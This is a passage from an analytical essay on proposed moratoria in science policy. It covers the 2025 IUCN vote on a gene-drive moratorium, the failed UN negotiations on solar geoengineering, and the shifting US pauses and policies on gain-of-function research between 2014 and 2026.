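IUCN votes on its motions, so supporters of a moratorium could hope to win there without persuading everyone. IUCN had set a precedent in 2004 by calling for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms. The French pollinator charity POLLINIS sponsored the new motion with seven groups from Benin, Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Pakistan and Switzerland, according to IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*.

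The motion covered much more than gene drives. The version that went to the plenary, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, would have had members "only consider" releases that did not involve modified wild organisms able to replicate and spread in nature. That excluded gene-drive organisms and modified communities of microbes. The motion also ruled out self-spreading vaccines and the dispersal of genetic material to silence genes. The halt would last "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise".

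Motion 133 and the 2018 UN decision both use the phrase "only consider", but the UN decision let a government satisfy the conditions by doing its own assessment. Under Motion 133, no assessment would have been enough without a vote of the congress, which meets every four years. As written, Motion 133 was therefore a real moratorium, although IUCN cannot legally bind anyone.

The drafters had also tried to win over doubters by offering "precautionary deferment" as an alternative title. The original preamble called the engineering of wild species incompatible with the values of conservation, while an alternative acknowledged only "disagreement" about this. The sponsors were combining a principled-conflict moratorium with a risk-management one, and the alternatives moved the proposal towards risk management.

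Members also considered Motion 87, which proposed a policy of case-by-case decisions on synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. IUCN (2025) says that the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. The policy's preparation included a citizens' assembly of representatives from 15 member organisations and two rounds of review that produced more than 800 comments. POLLINIS argued that the two motions were compatible, because the policy dealt with procedure and did not address specific scenarios. Negotiators discussed reconciling them but decided to keep them separate.

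The members considered Motion 87 first. Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues (2025) report in *IUCN World Conservation Congress Highlights* that on 14 October Germany asked to postpone it until members could read the text of Motion 133. The chair refused, some members challenged his ruling, and a vote upheld it. Members then amended Motion 87 and adopted it. Revive & Restore, an American group that funds genetic research for conservation, reported a majority of 88 per cent.

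Motion 133 came up the next day, the last day of the congress. *Summary of the 2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Australian foundation Minderoo objected that the motion broke IUCN's statutes because it contradicted international obligations under the biodiversity convention. In arguing against the moratorium, Minderoo cited the 2018 decision, which ETC Group had welcomed as nearly a moratorium itself. Four conservation groups disputed the objection, and the president suggested sending it to a committee. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which opposed the moratorium, then called for a vote to end the debate and narrowly won it. Members approved all five amendments to Motion 133 but narrowly rejected the amended motion.

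### Two houses and one vote

IUCN counts votes in two houses, and a motion needs a simple majority in both. States and government agencies (Category A) form one house. Non-governmental organisations and Indigenous peoples' organisations (Categories B and C) vote together in the other. Without the two-house rule, IUCN's more than 1,200 non-governmental and Indigenous members could easily outvote its 92 states.

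A one-vote loss gives little idea of how much support a motion had. If governments split 60 to 61 on a motion and the other house backs it by 400 to 200, the motion fails by one vote despite having 460 of the 721 votes. For Motion 133, the one-vote figure comes from GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) and Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, neither of which identifies the house. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) confirm that the motion failed after all its amendments passed.

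Many members seem to have agreed with POLLINIS that the motions were compatible. One house split almost evenly on Motion 133. If 88 per cent of the same voters backed Motion 87, at least 38 per cent must have supported both. This estimate is rough because it assumes that turnout was similar on the two days and that the 88 per cent applied in that house.

### Research and irreversible release

Andrea Crisanti, a Target Malaria researcher at Imperial College London, told Scientific American in 2016 that a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology". He and others expected it to complicate research, frighten off funders and prevent field tests. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, made the less self-interested argument that a halt would have stopped the studies needed to judge whether and how to proceed, and would also have hurt efforts to rein in gene drives.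 Researchers were testing in laboratory worms whether they could confine a drive to one area. If that worked, it would reduce the danger that worried the campaigners, but a ban on laboratory work would have stopped the tests.

A risk-management moratorium may never end if it lasts until people understand the risk but also stops them from studying it. This objection is serious, and it is strongest against the 2016 call, which covered laboratory research.

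Motion 133's sponsors had learned from this and asked for contained research to continue. That only partly answers Oye, because experiments in laboratory cages cannot show how a drive behaves in a forest, and a field trial of an unconfined drive is itself a release. The motion also made the end of the halt depend on a vote without stating what evidence would be enough, so researchers could not have known whether reassuring results would count.

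The case for a halt is that a release cannot be undone, while members can vote to lift a halt that proves mistaken. POLLINIS argued in its memorandum that gene drives and self-spreading vaccines have no recall mechanism, and that studying one engineered organism cannot predict its effects across an ecosystem. The change might spread to other species or remove one on which a food web depends. Case-by-case assessment would miss cumulative effects and rely on models that are unreliable for complex systems. International liability rules were not ready either.

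Consent is a separate difficulty, because a village can refuse a trial on its own land but insects released elsewhere could still spread there. Grist reports that Indigenous organisations, including the Amazon federation that co-sponsored the motion, wanted rules on free, prior and informed consent before anyone considered research applications.

Opponents replied that waiting also does irreversible harm, because extinct species do not come back and malaria kills people every year. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society told Truthdig that a blanket pause would rule out tools that could protect both people and wildlife. The motion's breadth was a real weakness, because the argument from irreversibility is strongest for organisms designed to spread and weaker for a frog edited to resist disease, whose descendants inherit the change at the ordinary rate. A motion limited to self-spreading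 organisms would have fitted the argument better and might have won the one more vote needed to pass.

The two sides also disagreed about whether existing safeguards were adequate. More than 100 scientists and policy experts signed a letter stating that no robust framework could guarantee against ecological harm. Yet the motion's preamble noted that existing agreements and guidance "already provide a framework for assessing and managing potential risks". National authorities can act without a moratorium. Grist reports that a nonprofit released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in August 2025 and that the authorities shut the project down a week later.

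### Campaigns and their money

Groups organised on both sides of the moratorium vote. Supporters included Save Our Seeds and POLLINIS, and had a dedicated website. Revive & Restore, which opposed the moratorium, had a direct interest because the result would affect projects it funds. Its *Innovation Wins* (2025) calls the defeat of Motion 133 "mission critical" and says advocates worked to make sure every delegate understood the stakes. More than 100 scientists signed a rival letter asking IUCN to keep gene editing available. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) welcomed Motion 87 partly because it allowed research on malaria and dengue to continue.

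Malick Shahbaz Ahmed, whose Pakistani foundation co-sponsored Motion 133, complained that "a few well-resourced technology developers" had shaped IUCN's agenda. Target Malaria, a gene drive project, had raised tens of millions of dollars by 2016, but that money was for research. GMWatch describes two of the groups behind Motion 87 as well financed, but gives no figures for what either campaign spent.

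The best-documented funding came from the German environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which paid for the drafting of Motion 87. This does not fit well with the claim that votes were bought, because Germany asked to delay the motion. The British votes listed by GMWatch do not fit it well either. Of the 19 British members that voted on Motion 87, 17 supported it, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and the World Wide Fund for Nature's British branch. Lobbying may have influenced them, but they are not technology developers.

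### The rule or the substance

The moratorium proposed in 2016 would probably have failed under majority voting too, unless the EU or much of Asia had supported it. The countries that Inter Press Service listed in favour had roughly 70 votes, even counting every African and Caribbean state, and a majority required 99 of 196. The consensus rule made defeat certain and shaped the wording of the substitute.

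Government support for a moratorium seems to have been weaker by 2018. IISD names only two groups as calling for one outright, La Via Campesina and an Indigenous peoples' forum, and both were observers. The African Group asked for more guidance on risk assessment. A majority vote might have kept the word "refrain" in the EU's compromise, but the conditions would have been much the same.

The 2025 vote is different because it was close enough that the order of the motions, the closing of the debate or one delegate's absence from the room could have changed the result. The two-house rule could also have decided the outcome if only one house favoured the motion. If both houses opposed it, the motion would have failed even without the rule.

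The rule did not block every moratorium. In 2021 IUCN's members voted overwhelmingly for one on deep-sea mining, with 81 governments and government agencies in favour, as Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining receives a resounding rejection from conservation authorities* reported. Supporters of that moratorium also warned of irreversible damage. But few conservationists have a use for seabed mining, whereas some of those voting on Motion 133 hoped to use engineered organisms themselves.

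## Opposed from both sides: solar geoengineering

Governments replaced the gene-drive moratoria proposed in 2016 and 2018 with milder texts, but they could not agree on even a milder text for solar geoengineering. In 2019 and again in February 2024, Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of the technology. Switzerland withdrew the 2024 resolution after African and other states wanted it to recognise their call for a "non-use" agreement and the United States and Saudi Arabia refused. Switzerland never proposed a halt. The closest governments have come to adopting one for solar geoengineering is a 2010 decision under the biodiversity convention, and they still disagree about whether it is a moratorium.

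### How it would cool the Earth

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts more. Reflecting about 1.5 per cent of the absorbed sunlight would therefore roughly cancel the extra heat. The methods Herzog and Parson describe include spraying reflective droplets into the upper atmosphere and brightening clouds at sea with salt spray. Some could cool the planet within about a year and would cost hundreds or thousands of times less than achieving the same cooling by cutting emissions.

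Solar geoengineering would only approximately restore the earlier climate. Rainfall would not return exactly to its old patterns, carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the ocean, and some methods might damage the ozone layer. If spraying offset several degrees of warming for decades and then stopped, that warming would return within months. The low cost is also a danger, because a dozen or so powers could afford to act alone.

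### Decision X/33 and what it asks

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision X/33. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces paragraph 8(w), which is meant to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" before there is "an adequate scientific basis" for them and the risks have been properly considered. The paragraph exempts small studies in "a controlled setting" if scientists need them to gather specific data and have first assessed the environmental impact. A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering to include reflecting sunlight and removing carbon from the air on a large scale.

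Read alone, the paragraph is a risk-management moratorium with a scope, an exception and an end, but it is one item in a long list of guidance. The list's opening line "Invites Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities" to "consider the guidance below", so a government that considers the guidance and rejects it has still complied with the decision.

People who call X/33 a moratorium cite the paragraph, while those who disagree point to the opening of the list. Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, call it a de facto moratorium. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), uses the word without qualification but adds that governments have yet to work out criteria for judging experiments. Herzog and Parson call the decision nonbinding. The evidence of how governments responded to it favours the sceptics. The convention's secretariat asked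 them in 2013 and 2015 what measures they had taken, and lists replies from five: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. Many of the others may have had no geoengineering to stop. The United States has never joined the convention, so even a binding decision would not have applied to it.

The paragraph also leaves unclear when the halt would end. It applies "in the absence of" effective global regulation and "until" the science is adequate, which could mean that either development ends the halt or that both are required. Neither condition is close to being met. In 2012 the parties noted that there was "no common understanding" of where control mechanisms should be placed, and in 2016, according to InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they recalled that existing law was "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

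The parties reaffirmed the paragraph at their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia. The decision, as quoted by Geoengineering Monitor, "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments" to act on it. ETC Group (2024) considered this stronger than the original. "Urges" is a stronger verb than "invites", but the paragraph still only invites governments to consider guidance, so they can implement it by doing no more than that.

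### A binding rule that waits for acceptances

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste in the ocean, adopted a binding amendment that prohibits "marine geoengineering". Researchers could still study ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients so that plankton take up more carbon, if they had a national permit. No comparable rule exists for reflecting sunlight.

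The amendment is not yet in force because two-thirds of the protocol's more than fifty parties must first accept it, and a decade after its adoption only a handful had. Umweltbundesamt nonetheless presented the marine rules in 2019 as the only binding and detailed international rules and a model for the rest.

Governments can leave an amendment like this unratified without penalty, so nobody needs to campaign against it. Herzog and Parson give two reasons to expect little from it in any case: evidence was growing that ocean fertilisation does not work well as a climate measure, and neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the protocol. A government with no fertilisation projects to regulate has little reason to spend parliamentary time accepting the amendment.

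### Switzerland's two attempts

All 193 UN member states belong to the UN Environment Assembly, which in practice works by consensus. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries, including Mexico, Senegal and South Korea, proposed an assessment of geoengineering. Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, in Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed*, describe the dispute as largely the United States and Saudi Arabia against the European Union. The United States wanted any assessment to go to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has a narrower scientific remit than the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Switzerland withdrew the proposal, and supporters of an assessment blamed the failure on the EU's insistence on precaution and on the decision to cover carbon removal and sunlight reflection in one text.

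Switzerland returned in February 2024 with a draft resolution on solar geoengineering alone. According to Chatterjee (2024), in *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6*, it would have set up a "scientific expert group" and had UNEP report on the state of the science, the actors in the field, the risks and benefits, and the ethics. Nothing in the draft, as she describes it, would have halted research or deployment. Schonhardt (2024), in *Solar geoengineering proposal withdrawn at UN summit*, called it a proposal to expand research. That goes further than the Swiss text did, although the report was to include "recommendations for further work", which a suspicious reader might have expected to favor more research.

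Monaco joined Switzerland as a proponent, and Georgia and Israel co-sponsored the text. Senegal and Guinea had also supported it but withdrew at a preparatory meeting. Djibouti then spoke for the African Group, whose environment ministers had called in August 2023 for a "global governance mechanism for non-use" of the technology. Djibouti argued that solar geoengineering would shift responsibility away from the people who had changed the climate, and that governments would treat it as a silver bullet. The group wanted the resolution to record the ministers' call, and Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji agreed.

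Mexico had co-sponsored the 2019 text. Since then an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons filled with aerosol over Baja California without asking the Mexican government. Mexico now wanted the resolution to cite X/33 and to deplore experiments carried out without consent.

The United States opposed any mention of non-use or of existing moratoria but could accept the words "precautionary approach". When others proposed a governance mechanism, it asked who would govern, what counted as use and which technology they meant. These were fair drafting questions, but they also served the interests of the United States, which did not want the rules. Saudi Arabia objected to non-use, moratoria and also the precautionary principle.

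Governments also disagreed about what an assessment should contain. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Japan and India wanted it to cover only the science, including benefits as well as risks. The African Group and the EU wanted it to cover ethics, security and regulation, and to concentrate on risks. Pakistan proposed replacing "potential risks" with "unacceptable risks" throughout, which would have settled the question before the assessment began. The United States preferred to leave the work to the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate science. Biermann and Gupta, who support non-use, report that some delegations were alarmed that a leading solar geoengineering researcher was co-chairing the programme's project on the subject.

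Negotiators reduced the text to a proposal to explore the need for a repository of existing information. They could not agree on that either, because they did not trust one another over who would add what to the repository. Switzerland withdrew the resolution on 29 February.

### Why no decision survived

The states in Nairobi fell roughly into three groups. The rankings below simplify what the delegates said to show each group's order of preference among a non-use agreement, an assessment and no decision.

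| Group of states | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use states, led by the African Group | Non-use agreement | No decision | Assessment |
| Assessment states, such as Switzerland and the EU's members | Assessment | Non-use agreement | No decision |
| States keeping their options open, led by the United States | Assessment | No decision | Non-use agreement |

No group in this table ranks no decision first. But under a consensus rule, a group can block any proposal it likes less than no decision. The non-use states block the assessment and the United States blocks the non-use agreement, so there is no proposal left to adopt. The outcome is no decision whenever each proposal has at least one group that likes it less than no decision, however many states would accept it.

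Majority voting would change the result. Suppose the three groups have 80, 65 and 48 of the 193 votes, in the order of the table. An assessment would then beat both no decision and a non-use agreement by 113 to 80, and a non-use agreement would beat no decision by 145 to 48. If the non-use states had 97 votes, they could pass a non-use agreement alone. This is presumably part of why Biermann and Gupta suggest taking the matter to the UN General Assembly, where countries of the Global South have a majority. But the General Assembly could not require the United States to comply.

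Both groups of objectors had a fallback if the talks failed. The non-use states still had X/33, and Legal Planet reports that they might have seen a science-only resolution as undermining it. The United States remained free to set its own policy, and one delegate suggested to McLaren and Corry that the country believed it had a technological lead to protect.

The first row of the table is open to challenge. Hassan (2024), in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*, disputes press reports that climate-vulnerable countries had rejected the resolution. She observed the talks for DSG, a group that promotes deliberation on the subject. She reports that the African Group did not oppose adoption and proposed the repository text that became the basis for the last negotiations. If she is right, these states preferred some kind of assessment to nothing, and the table would predict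 a deal.

A better explanation treats the assessment as two possible studies, a narrow one by climate scientists and a broad inquiry into ethics and regulation. The African Group thought the narrow study was worse than nothing. The United States seems to have thought the same of the broad inquiry, since it said it saw no need for the resolution and would not support an expert group under UNEP. Each version therefore had an opponent, and a repository could have become either one because its contents had not been agreed. Hassan herself puts more weight on the delegations' shortage of time and expertise. More time might have helped, but the United States had made much the same objection about the venue five years earlier.

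### After Nairobi

*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that nobody submitted a draft on solar geoengineering at the next Assembly, in December 2025. The subject came up only in corridors and side events. MyJoyOnline reports that the Assembly does not meet again until December 2027. African environment ministers have asked their governments to promote non-use in every relevant negotiation, according to the campaign's own page, *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*.

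UNEP did some of the work without a resolution. In May 2026 it published a working paper that found solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but treated continued research under global oversight as prudent. This summary comes from *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026), which opposes the working paper.

Individual governments have acted faster, since they need nobody else's agreement. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would not permit solar geoengineering experiments. Biermann and Gupta call this a ban, while Hassan writes only that Mexico was "moving to ban" them. In the United States, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025 prohibited releasing substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight. Some supporters of these laws were worried about "chemtrails", aircraft trails that they believed, without evidence, to be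 secret spraying. They had little in common with the academics and African ministers who want non-use. A state can stop a company from launching balloons on its territory, but particles released into the upper atmosphere elsewhere would still spread over it.

### Eighteen proposals for a halt

If someone in Nairobi had proposed a moratorium, the delegates would have had to choose among several versions. By 2016 Herzog and Parson had found eighteen proposals for a halt on geoengineering, from people ranging from outright opponents to cautious supporters. These include decision X/33 and a proposal by Parson himself and the researcher David Keith.

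All eighteen proposals would stop large-scale deployment, but they differ on almost everything else. Suppose a team wants to release a kilogram of reflective dust from a balloon to see how the particles clump together. Some proposals set a numerical limit on scale and would probably allow the experiment. Under others, the decision would depend on whether the team was studying the atmosphere or developing a tool for cooling it, and the drafters give little guidance on how to tell. The strictest proposals would stop all field experiments, however small. A few are so vague that they might also cover the computer simulation the team ran beforehand.

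The conditions for ending a halt vary just as much. Some halts would last until the public had more knowledge and confidence, others until governments agreed on rules for research or for all geoengineering. Another condition was adequate limits on global greenhouse gas emissions. Governments might agree on research rules within a few years, while a halt that depends on emissions falling could last for decades. The proposals also differ on who should act. Under some, scientists would hold back voluntarily, while under others, governments would regulate or withhold funds.

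Most of the eighteen never explain what the halt is meant to achieve. One author of a draft declaration from a 2014 conference told Herzog and Parson that it was not a moratorium proposal. ETC Group used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. The non-use agreement is clearer. Its supporters set no date or condition for ending it, which makes it a ban.

### The argument for non-use

By May 2024 more than 500 scholars from 67 countries had signed the call for a non-use agreement, and more than 1,900 civil society organisations had endorsed it, according to Biermann and Gupta. Gupta also co-wrote a November 2026 article in *Earth System Governance*, summarised by the University of Amsterdam, that makes the legal case.

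The article starts from the principle that precaution ordinarily means restraining an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. A drug company can get such evidence by testing a pill on a few hundred volunteers. But there is only one climate, and Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and co-author, argues that only full-scale deployment could show how solar geoengineering affects the climate and ecosystems. People would then already be living with the consequences. Since nobody can obtain the evidence safely, the authors conclude that governments should commit not to develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it.

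Precaution can also be read as guarding against warming itself. This reading has become more pressing as the world nears 1.5°C of warming, the limit that governments set as a goal in the Paris Agreement. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, the article's lead author, accepts that limiting the harm of exceeding 1.5°C is the most serious argument on the other side. She replies that solar geoengineering would hide the warming, make it easier to go on emitting, and leave later generations dependent on it. It would mean "answering one experiment on the climate system with a second". Herzog and Parson, who favour research, strengthen her point about dependence by noting that the hopeful scenarios assume decades of competent management, for which history offers few precedents.

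Small experiments cannot reveal how solar geoengineering would affect the whole planet. This is a strong argument against deployment but a weaker one against small outdoor experiments, which may still be harmless and may answer smaller questions, such as how droplets behave in cold air. Herzog and Parson point out that the proposed field studies would typically disturb the environment less than one long-distance flight. The main objection to them is "lock-in", the fear that research creates careers, companies and institutions that then create pressure for deployment. This political prediction is hard to test. Make Sunsets and the Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions both appeared while public funding was still modest, so halting public research would not be enough to keep commercial interests out.

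### The argument against stopping research

A halt on research restrains only the people who observe it. Herzog and Parson found that, without public programmes, people had still run a few small experiments by using private money, relying on gaps in regulation and concealing their intentions. These experiments had provoked opposition and taught scientists little. Stardust has reportedly begun indoor tests of a system for dispersing reflective particles without disclosing what the particles are made of. If a company or a government started spraying, other countries would need their own research to detect it, judge its effects and challenge the sprayer's claims about them.

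Poorer countries would be at the greatest disadvantage, because they already have the least access to information. Switzerland made this point in its closing statement in Nairobi, and civil society and youth groups made it again to Hassan and Thompson in 2025. One representative told them, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." Some of the people they spoke to also wanted non-use or a moratorium, and saw no contradiction between opposing deployment and wanting to learn more.

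As with gene drives, a halt on research would also make it hard to end a moratorium that, like X/33, remains in place until there is scientific evidence to justify lifting it. Supporters of non-use do not mind, because they do not want their restriction to end. They add that general atmospheric and climate research would remain unrestricted and would still provide some knowledge. But computer models leave out much of what could go wrong in practice, as McLaren and Corry stress, and a government considering solar geoengineering after several failed harvests might have little else to rely on. Supporters of non-use have a better reply about power. Taking part in research does not give a country a veto over deployment, and the African Group had good reason to want the veto first.

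McLaren and Corry suggest that a moratorium on development and deployment could make research easier to accept, because countries that fear a rush to deployment would have less reason to oppose studying the technology. They found that virtually every country in the 2024 talks regarded deployment as illegitimate, and all eighteen proposals would stop large-scale deployment. Of the possible halts, this one probably had the widest potential support. But the United States had objected even to mentioning existing moratoria.

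## Disputes over what is covered: gain-of-function research

The eighteen proposals for a halt on solar geoengineering would each stop a different set of experiments, but no government has had to apply any of them to a working laboratory. In contrast, when the US government paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and again in 2025, officials had to go through grants and decide which ones to stop. Both times, scientists objected to stopping some of the projects, and critics objected to letting some of the others continue.

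Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the term covers much ordinary biology, such as altering a bacterium so that it makes insulin, but the policy disputes concern experiments that could make a virus or other microbe deadlier or better at spreading. Scientists do such work to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Critics answer that an accident could release such a microbe and that published results could help someone build a weapon.

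### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. After an outcry, 39 influenza researchers promised in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them. The halt lasted until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Its scope caused little trouble because it covered one kind of virus and the signatories were the ones doing the experiments.

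In October 2014, after a summer of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for a wider set of projects. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It was meant to last until the government adopted a policy for such research. The White House also asked scientists who already had public or private funding for this work to stop it voluntarily.

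Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, said when the pause ended that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The rules allowed an exception if an agency head judged the work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of the MERS teams wanted a laboratory animal to test treatments on, and it is hard to see what the public gained from stopping them. But if nearly half of the projects could resume, the pause either covered too much research or was enforced too leniently, and we can't tell which from the number of exceptions alone.

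The pause may also have failed to cover work that it should have. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for the magazine *Reason*, points out that NIH's infectious-disease institute continued to fund experiments with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the institute, told senators in 2021 that these were not gain-of-function research. Under the 2014 wording, that depended on what a reasonable person, before the altered viruses were made, would have expected them to do in mammals, and officials and critics never agreed on what that expectation should have been.

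In December 2017 the government adopted a review framework, as planned, and lifted the pause. Agencies could again fund the work, but a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, would first weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments. The framework applied to experiments expected to produce a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, rather than to particular named viruses. According to Britschgi, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, and the Wuhan experiments never reached it.

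### The 2024 policy and its last-minute replacement

Covid showed a weakness in the 2017 wording. The disease kills a far smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it spread so easily that it devastated much of the world. A definition that required high virulence might have exempted from review an experiment that produced a similar pathogen. In autumn 2022, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that a federal advisory board had proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

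Many scientists feared the proposal would cover too much, and the rules that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released in May 2024 were narrower, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They still covered more experiments than before. OSTP divided the work into two categories:

- Category 1 was "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could misuse to do harm. It applied to a list of agents, which University of Utah guidance gives as the toxins and pathogens that federal law already controls, those in the highest risk group, and some from the group below.
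- Category 2 was research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It had no list. It applied to any pathogen that an experiment could turn into a serious pandemic threat by making it more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity.

The policy's drafters avoided the term "gain of function" because it was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter control of this research since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review. Universities were more worried about the extra work, and COGR, an association of research institutions, wrote of "substantial new burdens".

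The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, after a year for preparation. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 7 May, NIH withdrew its plan for applying the 2024 policy and stopped taking applications for work that met the order's definition, according to its *Implementation Update*.

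The 2024 policy is an unusual case among abandoned moratoria because it was a regulation, and a halt replaced it. In 2017 officials ended a halt by adopting rules, which is how a risk-management moratorium is supposed to end, but in 2025 the government had rules ready and chose a halt instead. Two months after the 2025 order, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies were back in force for research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

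### The forty suspended projects

According to the University of Maine, NIH announced in June 2025 that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by institutions in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other projects that met the definition. The following month it suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Scientists do not usually consider the tuberculosis bacterium capable of causing an explosive epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not use a pathogen directly.

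The order's wording helps explain why it could cover the tuberculosis projects. One of the outcomes it lists is making a microbe resistant to a useful drug. People who study how bacteria become resistant often produce resistant bacteria, so their projects fit the description even when their methods are ordinary. Resistant strains are a reasonable concern because they endanger anyone who catches them, but the danger the president's health officials described when he signed the order was a new pandemic virus.

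Critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list. Britschgi reports that it included almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had praised the order as a "major step", said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have stopped. He accused the NIH staff responsible for virology of nullifying the order by failing to report the projects. There is no public evidence of what those staff intended. They may have read the definition more narrowly than Ebright does, or judged that their projects would not have serious consequences. NIH said it strongly supported the order.

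OSTP missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before the agency let him go in August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had heard at NIH were about how much the public would see and whether officials could waive the ban, for instance on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests that the delay may also have happened because OSTP was busy with AI policy and the health secretary with vaccines.

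The suspension was to last at least until the new policy was finished, so the delay set the tuberculosis researchers back another ten months or more. Meanwhile, any virology project that NIH had failed to identify continued.

### Three definitions

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026. The White House released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research involving countries, institutions or individuals of concern. The table compares its gain-of-function rules with those of 2014 and 2024.

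| | Funding pause, October 2014 | Policy of May 2024, due to start in May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Category 1: listed agents and toxins. Category 2: any pathogen that an experiment could make a pandemic threat | Any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm living things, food, supplies or natural resources |
| Effects | More harm, or more spread through the air, in mammals | Category 1: a list of effects, including drug resistance. Category 2: more transmission, virulence or immune evasion, or the revival of an extinct pandemic pathogen | Seven outcomes, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences" |
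| Result | No new funding, with case-by-case exceptions | Extra review before and during funding | No funding. Doubtful cases go to review |
| Who decides | The funding agency | Researcher, institution and funding agency, with a department-level panel for Category 2 | Researcher, institution and funding agency, with one outside review body for doubtful cases |
| Main omissions | Privately funded work, except by voluntary agreement | Privately funded work | Privately funded work and most purely computational work |

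The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness against it;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
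- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The seven effects are nearly the same as those the government used in 2012 to identify dual-use research. At that time they applied only to work with 15 listed agents and toxins, and a project that matched one of the effects received extra oversight. The 2026 policy extends them to every biological agent, and a matching project may lose its funding.

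The policy's definition of an agent excludes very little. Even a mould that spoils bread meets it, because it causes food to deteriorate. The policy's scope therefore depends almost entirely on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy describes these as substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It does not say how probable the harm must be. A footnote adds that the benefit of medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm, although the policy's opening page says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance".

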